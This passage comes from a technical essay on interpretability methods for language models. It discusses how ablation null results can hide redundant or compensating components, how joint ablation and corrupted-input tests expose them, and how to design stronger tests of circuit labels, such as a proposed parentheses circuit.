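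The responses were close to straight lines. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood. They also tested ten heads in the indirect object circuit, and seven followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

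Correction also happens without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, on nearly every token of ordinary text. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution, so removing that contribution should also remove some of the correction. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this correction can't explain its backup heads.

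Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads' net response grew with each removal, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. Once the suppression is gone, the model can't compensate any further by reducing it.

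### Two switches

Redundancy can hide a component's effect even if no other component changes in response to the ablation. For example, suppose a lamp is lit whenever at least one of two switches is on. When both are on, turning off just one leaves the lamp lit, but turning off both puts it out. Someone who tested the switches separately would wrongly conclude that neither controls the lamp.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. For example, a working main light pre-empts an emergency light that comes on only when the main light fails. If the backup is perfect, removing either light alone leaves the room lit, just as with the two switches. But when nothing is removed, both switches carry current, while only the main light does. Measuring direct effects can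 therefore distinguish the two arrangements, though it can't detect a completely dormant backup.

The same can happen to a neuron near its maximum output. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its output is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is $-4$ plus 8 for each active input. The output is almost exactly 1 with both inputs active, 0.98 with one, and 0.02 with neither. Removing one of two active inputs therefore barely changes the output, even though either input alone is enough to activate the neuron.

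In 2024, Mueller considered pre-emption well established in language models but knew of no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect. Redundancy may also depend on the prompts. A component that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms could have the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries but different effects on more varied text.

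### Removing components together

Joint ablation reveals both kinds of redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start instead from a set $\mathcal{S}$ that researchers already know and score every other head $u$ by

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

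where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the removal changes the output. An irrelevant head has little effect in either state, while a dormant backup has an effect only once $\mathcal{S}$ is gone. They prove that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always tell the two apart.

In their tests, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Their score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

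They also tried 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because they sat at similar depths and removing them did similar damage. Removing these first brought the figure down to about 40%, which is no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but fixed the outputs of the heads selected by their score at their original values, the logit difference fell sharply. This confirms that the change in those heads' outputs had compensated for the loss of the name movers.

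*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives a broader example, with 50 sets of two or more heads whose joint removal pushed a model's output into a chosen target class, although removing any one of them alone did not. This is partly a result of the search method, which added a second head only if no single head was enough. Restoring heads was a better test. Across these sets and four single-head cases, the median score was 4 out of 15 test items correct with the heads removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all of them restored.

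A circuit can be incomplete even when it includes known backups. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. The results were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. The circuit was therefore still missing some of the model's other routes to the answer.

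### When the answer is nearly certain

A component's effect can also be hard to see because the prediction is saturated, meaning that the probability is already close to 100%, as it was for "DI" in Udell's test of the acronyms path. Suppose removing a component lowers the correct token's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged:

| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
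| 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.006 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.43 |

The component contributed the same amount in both cases, but the probability and the loss show it clearly only in the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the correct token's logit with those of its competitors. If the saturation is inside the model, as with the neuron above, logits don't help, and researchers would have to measure the neuron's input or remove both of its sources.

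### Corrupted inputs

Another way to find redundant components is to start from a prompt on which the model fails. Researchers corrupt the input, for example by changing a name, and then restore one component's original output. The two tests give opposite results for two simple arrangements:

| Test | Both components needed | Either component enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one on the original prompt | The behaviour stops | No change |
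| Restore one on the corrupted prompt | No change | The behaviour returns |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that searches using only the first test can't fully recover the "either" arrangement, and that using both tests gives more complete circuits. Mueller likewise recommends activating components where they are inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. A positive result shows that a component can produce the behaviour, but not that it normally does.

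A component might also be redundant on a normal input but necessary on a corrupted one, if the corruption disables the other routes to the answer. A small informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B appears to show this. The prompt listed four fruits and then counted off three, and the model had to name the fourth. When the answer was "Mango", zeroing all the attention heads in layer 12 left 93% of the logit difference. When one of the counted fruits was changed to corrupt the prompt, the same ablation removed nearly all of the logit difference.

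But the changed prompt was as well formed as the original and had its own correct answer, "Orange", which the intact model strongly preferred. The result may therefore show only that layer 12 matters more for one answer than for the other. The test used one pair of prompts and no matched control, so it is a reason to test components on several inputs but weak evidence for anything more general.

### What "important" has to mean

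Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect is important or irrelevant if later layers compensate perfectly for its removal. The answer depends on the purpose. Someone deleting components to make the model smaller can treat it as unimportant on the inputs tested, but an explanation of how the intact model reached its answer should include it.

A component may also matter to an intermediate step. Mueller examined a feature in a small Pythia model that helps to continue numbered lists. A previous circuit, found by measuring effects on the model's output, included this feature but none of the features that feed into it. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found earlier features that detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Those features help explain the behaviour, even if removing one of them hardly affects the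 final prediction.

Wang and colleagues used a more permissive standard. They kept a head in the circuit if removing it made a difference after they had removed some set of other heads. Every head passed, although some accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference. But there are so many possible sets that a long enough search might find one for almost any head. Passing is stronger evidence if researchers choose the set in advance and compare it with matched sets, as Gong and colleagues did.

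If removing a component changes nothing in any tested condition, including joint ablations and corrupted inputs, anyone who calls it important needs to say which of these other senses they mean and give evidence for it. The possibility that an undiscovered backup compensates for the removal isn't enough, because the same could be said of a component that does nothing.

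## What does a null result say about an interpretation, and which test would say more?

An interpretation of a circuit usually describes when the circuit is active, such as inside parentheses, and what it does there, such as raising the logit of a closing bracket. A researcher who ablates the circuit on random text and averages the effect over all positions doesn't check whether any of those positions meet the described condition, so a null result can occur whether the interpretation is right or wrong.

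### Four explanations of a flat average

| Explanation | State of the circuit on random text | Result that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Context-specific circuit, right label | Mostly inactive | The circuit is active mainly where the label implies, and removing it there changes the tokens that the label names |
| Context-specific circuit, wrong label | Mostly inactive | The circuit is active mainly in some other context, or removing it changes other tokens |
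| General-purpose part, test too weak | Often active | With more text or a better measure, removing it does more damage than matched controls on most kinds of text |
| Part masked by others | Active, but with little net effect | Removing it does clear damage once the parts that compensate for it are gone too |

Recording the circuit's activity in the intact model is enough to fill in the middle column. If the circuit is inactive at nearly every position, it is unlikely to be a general-purpose part. A researcher also has to look at the positions where it is active, because how often a circuit is active doesn't show whether its label is right. A circuit for parentheses and a circuit for stock-market abbreviations might both be active at one position in 1,000.

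More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A circuit might have the right label and still have a backup that masks the effect of ablating it in half of the passages where it is active.

### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how far a null result should shift belief between such explanations:

$$P(H \mid \text{null}) = \frac{P(\text{null} \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(\text{null} \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

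In this invented example, a researcher initially considers it equally likely that a circuit is context-specific with the right label, context-specific with the wrong label, or general-purpose. The test would give a null result 90% of the time for a context-specific circuit, whether its label is right or wrong, but only 10% of the time for a general-purpose one. After a null result, the probability that the circuit is context-specific with the right label is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 47%. The probability that it is context-specific with the wrong label is also 47%, and the probability that it is general-purpose is 5%.

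The null result is therefore strong evidence against a general-purpose part, but it leaves the odds between the right and the wrong label unchanged at 1 to 1. Repeating the test wouldn't change those odds, since another null result is equally likely under either label.

How strongly a null result counts against a general-purpose part also depends on the power of the test. In the next table, only the chance that the test misses such a part varies.

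| Chance of a null result from a general-purpose part | Right label | Wrong label | General-purpose part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 80% | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| 90% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The researcher in the last row has learned nothing. A few hundred snippets would probably reveal a part as influential as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, but could easily miss one that slightly adjusts every prediction. The example also leaves out masking. If masking is added as a fourth equally likely hypothesis and gives a null result 90% of the time, its probability after a null result is 32%, the same as for the right label and for the wrong label.

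A null result can count against a label if the test is large enough. Suppose the sample contains so many parentheses that a correctly labelled circuit would give a null result only 20% of the time, and a wrongly labelled one 90% of the time. After a null result, the probability is then 17% for the right label and 75% for the wrong one. A null result can be discounted as evidence against a label only when the test was unlikely to detect the effect that the label implies.

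*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the general problem of several explanations fitting the observations equally well. In that case, a Bayesian analysis leaves the probability spread across them, and estimating the same quantity more precisely doesn't help. Researchers should report all the surviving explanations and look for a measurement that would distinguish them.

In the example, such a measurement would test again, on new text, whether removing the circuit has an effect where the label implies it should and nowhere else. Suppose the probability of finding this pattern is 80% if the label is right and 10% under each of the other hypotheses. If the researcher finds it after the original null result, the probability that the label is right rises from 47% to 88%. The probability that the label is wrong falls to 11%, and the probability that the circuit is a general-purpose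 part falls to 1%.

### Labels that change with the text

Wrong labels may not be rare, because a label can look convincing on one body of text and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took neurons from the final layer of BERT, an older transformer that converts a sentence into vectors instead of predicting the next token, and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

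For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear label on its own, but none of the labels fits the other sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences that either most activated a neuron or were chosen at random, without telling them which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the vector space produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

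"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, and partly to the tendency of nearby sentences in that space to be alike. The most activating sentences in a dataset often come from one neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whatever the neuron encodes.

For each pair of a neuron and a common word, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset and 1.9% in all four. Chance would give about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning, but far fewer than it appears to have when tested on a single dataset.

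Udell's labels carry a similar risk, although SAE features differ from BERT's neurons and he also looked at the tokens each feature promotes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons defined by the token they promote may be less prone to the illusion, because their effect is more likely to be the same in every context. If so, the part of a label that describes the effect may be more reliable than the part that describes the context.

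Automatic labels can differ even when the text is the same. For one layer 6 feature in the SAEs that Udell used, though possibly not one on his path, Neuronpedia lists both "parentheses followed by numbers" and "punctuation marks, particularly closing parentheses". Both labels are compatible with a flat average on random text, but they lead to different predictions for a long bracketed remark with no numbers.

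Which components end up in a circuit can depend as much on the discovery method as on the task. Li and Subramani compared circuits of heads and MLP blocks from two discovery methods. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Circuits with little overlap can still do the same computation, but these results are a reason not to treat the name of a circuit's task as a description of what its components do.

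### A correct pattern with the wrong effect

A label can correctly describe when a component is active but misdescribe what it contributes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either correctly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could answer correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. They then tested each model on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, to see which rule it had learned.

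Some attention heads tracked where the nesting went wrong, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues removed this pattern by making all heads attend equally to every earlier token. Models with one type of these heads then followed the rule less, as expected, but models with the other type followed it more, so those heads had been working against the rule that their attention pattern seemed to support.

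The same ablation had substantial effects on the new strings but lowered accuracy on the ordinary ones by an average of only 0.6%. The effects on the two kinds of string were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms work on ordinary strings and become unreliable on unusual ones, and they conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

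The null result here came from the kind of text the models had been trained on, which is the reverse of the usual random-text test. The models were also tiny, with at most three layers. Even so, the experiment clearly shows that a null result on one body of text may not carry over to another, and why a test should check the effect as well as the context.

### When little change is the goal

In model editing, researchers alter a trained model's weights or activations to change one behaviour, such as which city the model gives as a company's head office. They want everything else to stay the same, so they hope to see little change when they test the edited model on random text.

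If the test was large enough, a null result shows that the edit has little average effect on that kind of text. It doesn't show that the edit worked, since an edit that does nothing would also pass. It also doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited part, because some other part might be just as easy to edit.

Researchers therefore also need to test an edit on the target fact and its rephrasings, where the answer should change, and on closely related facts, where it should not. An edit to the location of one company's head office is more likely to damage the model's facts about other companies than its predictions about the weather. Random text contains few sentences about the target or related facts, so serious damage to related facts could fail to show up in the average.

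Bushnaq and colleagues measured both the intended change and the side effects of their emoticon edit. Li and Subramani point out that model editing assumes circuits are modular, meaning that one can be changed without disturbing the rest. Their results make that assumption doubtful for circuits built from whole heads and MLP blocks.

### How much text should an explanation cover?

Researchers disagree about what a circuit has to explain, and a null result on random text means something different under each view.

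On the narrowest view, a circuit only has to explain its task. Rai and colleagues describe the standard approach, in which a dataset represents the task and a circuit is a faithful explanation if it preserves the model's behaviour on that dataset. A null result or a large effect on other text, such as a news report, would not count against that explanation. This view is reasonable because a model may well reuse the same component for many purposes. For example, a successor head that also completes acronyms is still part of how the model continues a series.

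The drawback of this view is that the explanation does little to show why these components in particular are involved. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be specific, because a component may be critical to one task only because it is critical to all of them. A null result on random text is then a good sign, provided the test had enough power. However, an account of how a circuit works on its own task can be correct even if the circuit isn't specific, so a lack of specificity is a better reason to narrow a label than to reject it.

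On the most demanding view, an explanation should hold on every input. Udell seems to have had something like this in mind when he hoped for no effect outside the circuit's context. Such an explanation would be the most useful for safety, where the inputs nobody thought to test may matter most. But it may be impossible to find one for a single component. In the bracket experiments, a quarter of the heads that had worked against the nesting rule attended to different tokens on the new strings than on the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to describe a mechanism in a way that always applies.

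*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, proposes a more workable standard. An interpretation that identifies a real mechanism should predict what happens when the text changes in a controlled way that keeps the mechanism in use and removes other routes to the same answer. It doesn't have to succeed on every input, but it does have to make predictions beyond the examples that suggested it.

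*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the choice of scope as part of the research question. No single explanation is correct for every purpose, but once researchers have fixed the inputs, the type of explanation and the measure of error, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. Narrowing the scope has a drawback, because when researchers ask fewer questions, at least as many explanations will answer all of them.

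A circuit's label often has a wider scope than the evidence for it. Readers will expect "the parentheses circuit" to be active in parentheses generally and not elsewhere, whereas "the circuit for this set of 200 prompts" implies nothing about other text. A researcher who uses the broader label should test the circuit on ordinary text, even if the original aim was only to explain a few prompts.

### Causal scrubbing on web text

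Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a detailed hypothesis about how a network works. Such a hypothesis implies that some activations don't matter for a given input, so researchers apply resample ablation to those activations and check whether the model still behaves the same way. The method's use on induction heads is a precedent for testing labels on web text.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, on passages from OpenWebText. To find positions where induction was likely to be useful, the researchers compared two simple ways of predicting the next token. The first used how often tokens follow each other in the corpus, and the second also used what had followed the current token earlier in the passage. If the second did better on average for a given token, they included positions that ended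 in that token.

They didn't select positions by whether induction gave the right answer there. Doing so would have built the expected result into the sample. They note that testing on a subset makes no claim about the rest of the text. Their hypotheses explained less when measured on all tokens.

On the selected positions, the intact model's loss was 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on other passages, the loss rose to 0.213. They then measured how much of this increase a hypothesis could restore:

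$$\text{share restored} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

They began with the standard account, in which the head's query and value come only from the tokens themselves and its key comes only from a previous-token head. This restored 35%, a loss of about 0.194. When they tested the claims separately, the value claim restored 90%, the key claim 79% and the query claim 51%.

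The researchers then revised the account step by step to allow for the last three tokens instead of one, heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, and places where the previous-token head behaves differently, such as after quotation marks. The final version restored 89%. They developed and tested these revisions on the same kind of positions, so the higher figure is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

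The gap between 35% and 89% also shows that an ablation effect in the right context supports a circuit's label, but not a full description of the steps inside it. Removing the induction heads clearly raised the loss where it should have, yet the first account of how they worked was substantially wrong.

### A better test for the parentheses path

The parentheses path is a good candidate for a stronger test because a program can check whether its condition is met. The design below divides random text into four cells, according to whether the label implies the path should be active and whether it is.

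Before running the ablation, the researcher writes down:

- the condition, for example that the passage contains an opening bracket that has not yet been closed;
- the effect, for example that removing the path lowers the odds that the next token begins with a closing bracket;
- the smallest effect that would support the label, and the results that would count against it.

Odds are a better measure here than the logit of ")" alone, because they don't change when all the logits fall by the same amount. Counting all tokens that begin with a closing bracket also includes those with a full stop or comma attached.

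The researcher then runs the intact model on random passages and records where any feature on the path is active. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* provides some evidence that dividing text by measured activity is useful. Ablating an attention head lowered the probability of its associated token more on prompts where the head was active.

Finally, the researcher removes the path at one position at a time and measures the prediction at that position. Removing it at every position, as Udell did, would let activity in one cell affect predictions in another. But the single-position test misses anything the path contributes to later tokens, so a researcher might want to run both.

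If the label is right, the cells should look like this:

| | Path active | Path inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Inside parentheses | A clear fall in the odds of a closing bracket, larger than the controls produce | No change, and few positions |
| Outside parentheses | Few positions, with effects no larger than the controls produce | No change, and most of the text |

For a path made of SAE features, the changes in the right-hand column must be exactly zero, so they are a check on the code. The useful information is how many positions fall in each cell. For a circuit made of attention heads, the researcher would also have to compare these cells with controls.

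### What the results might look like

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100,000 positions, 2,000 are inside parentheses. The change is in the natural logarithm of the odds of a closing bracket.

| Cell | Positions | Average change | Range of 95% of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, active | 1,200 | −1.8 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Inside, inactive | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside, active | 300 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
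| Outside, inactive | 97,700 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the path divides the odds of a closing bracket by about six where the path is active inside parentheses. But the average change over all 100,000 positions is −0.02, which would look like a null result in a small test. The same ablation gives strong evidence for the label when the researcher analyzes those active positions separately.

In the counts, 80% of the 1,500 positions where the path is active are inside parentheses, compared with 2% of all positions. The condition is therefore a good guide to where the path is active. But the path is active at only 60% of positions inside parentheses, so the label is somewhat too broad. Perhaps the path is active only near the end of a bracketed remark, or only in short ones.

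The cells that matter most are small, so a researcher can sample extra passages with brackets. This doesn't bias the average within a cell if the passages are otherwise random, and weighting each cell by its natural share of the text recovers the overall average. Each average should have a confidence interval that accounts for several positions being from the same passage.

### Controls for the ablation and for the label

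The test needs many matched controls of the kind that measure the noise floor. With $B$ random controls, the p-value for the path's effect is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with an effect at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* used one control per path, so the smallest p-value this method could give is 1/2, however large the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 controls are enough to bring the smallest possible p-value below 0.05.

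Testing several circuits requires more controls. The title of that paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. Udell had four graphs, so a simple correction would divide the threshold of 0.05 by four, and each path would then need at least 79 controls.

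These controls show whether removing the path has a larger effect than removing something else, but they don't test the condition in the label. A researcher can test the condition by shuffling the markings, for example by giving each passage the "inside" and "outside" markings of another passage of the same length. If the path's activity matches the shuffled markings just as well as the real ones, the condition doesn't explain that activity.

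A second control changes the text by replacing the bracket with a comma in passages such as "the dealer (a retired teacher". If the path tracks parentheses, it should become inactive. If it stays active, it may track remarks that interrupt a sentence, which are often but not always in brackets. *Position* calls for controlled changes of this kind. Repeating the test on another source, such as novels or computer code, would test whether the label holds beyond web pages.

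### The most affected positions

The researcher should also rank all positions by how much the prediction changed and read the top 50 or so, whichever cell they come from. This can reveal a role that the label doesn't mention, such as a large effect on years or abbreviations outside parentheses.

Reading examples in this way needs a baseline too, because readers can mistake chance similarities for a pattern. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people sometimes saw patterns even in random sets of sentences, and one annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. A reader who doesn't know which passages come from the path and which are controls is less likely to find a pattern just because the label suggests it. Any new label from this reading is a hypothesis that the researcher has to test on fresh text.

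### Results that would refute the label

Suppose that only 30 of the 1,500 active positions were inside parentheses. That is 2%, the same share as in the text as a whole, so the path's activity would be unrelated to parentheses. If most of the active positions followed a capital letter, and removing the path there mainly changed how the model completed abbreviations, the label would be wrong, even though the average effect over random text might be as small as before.

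A label can correctly describe when a path is active but be wrong about its effect. Suppose the path is active mainly inside parentheses, but removing it changes the log odds of a closing bracket by an average of 0.05, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15. If the researcher had set 0.5 as the smallest fall that would support the label, the result would rule out an effect of that size. The path might still respond to parentheses, but the test would not support the claim that it helps to close them.

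Someone could still defend the label by arguing that other components compensated for the missing path. The researcher should decide in advance how to check this, for example by measuring the path's direct effect on the closing bracket or by also removing a specified set of possible backups. If those tests also show no effect of the predicted size, the researcher should give up the claim that the path promotes closing brackets.
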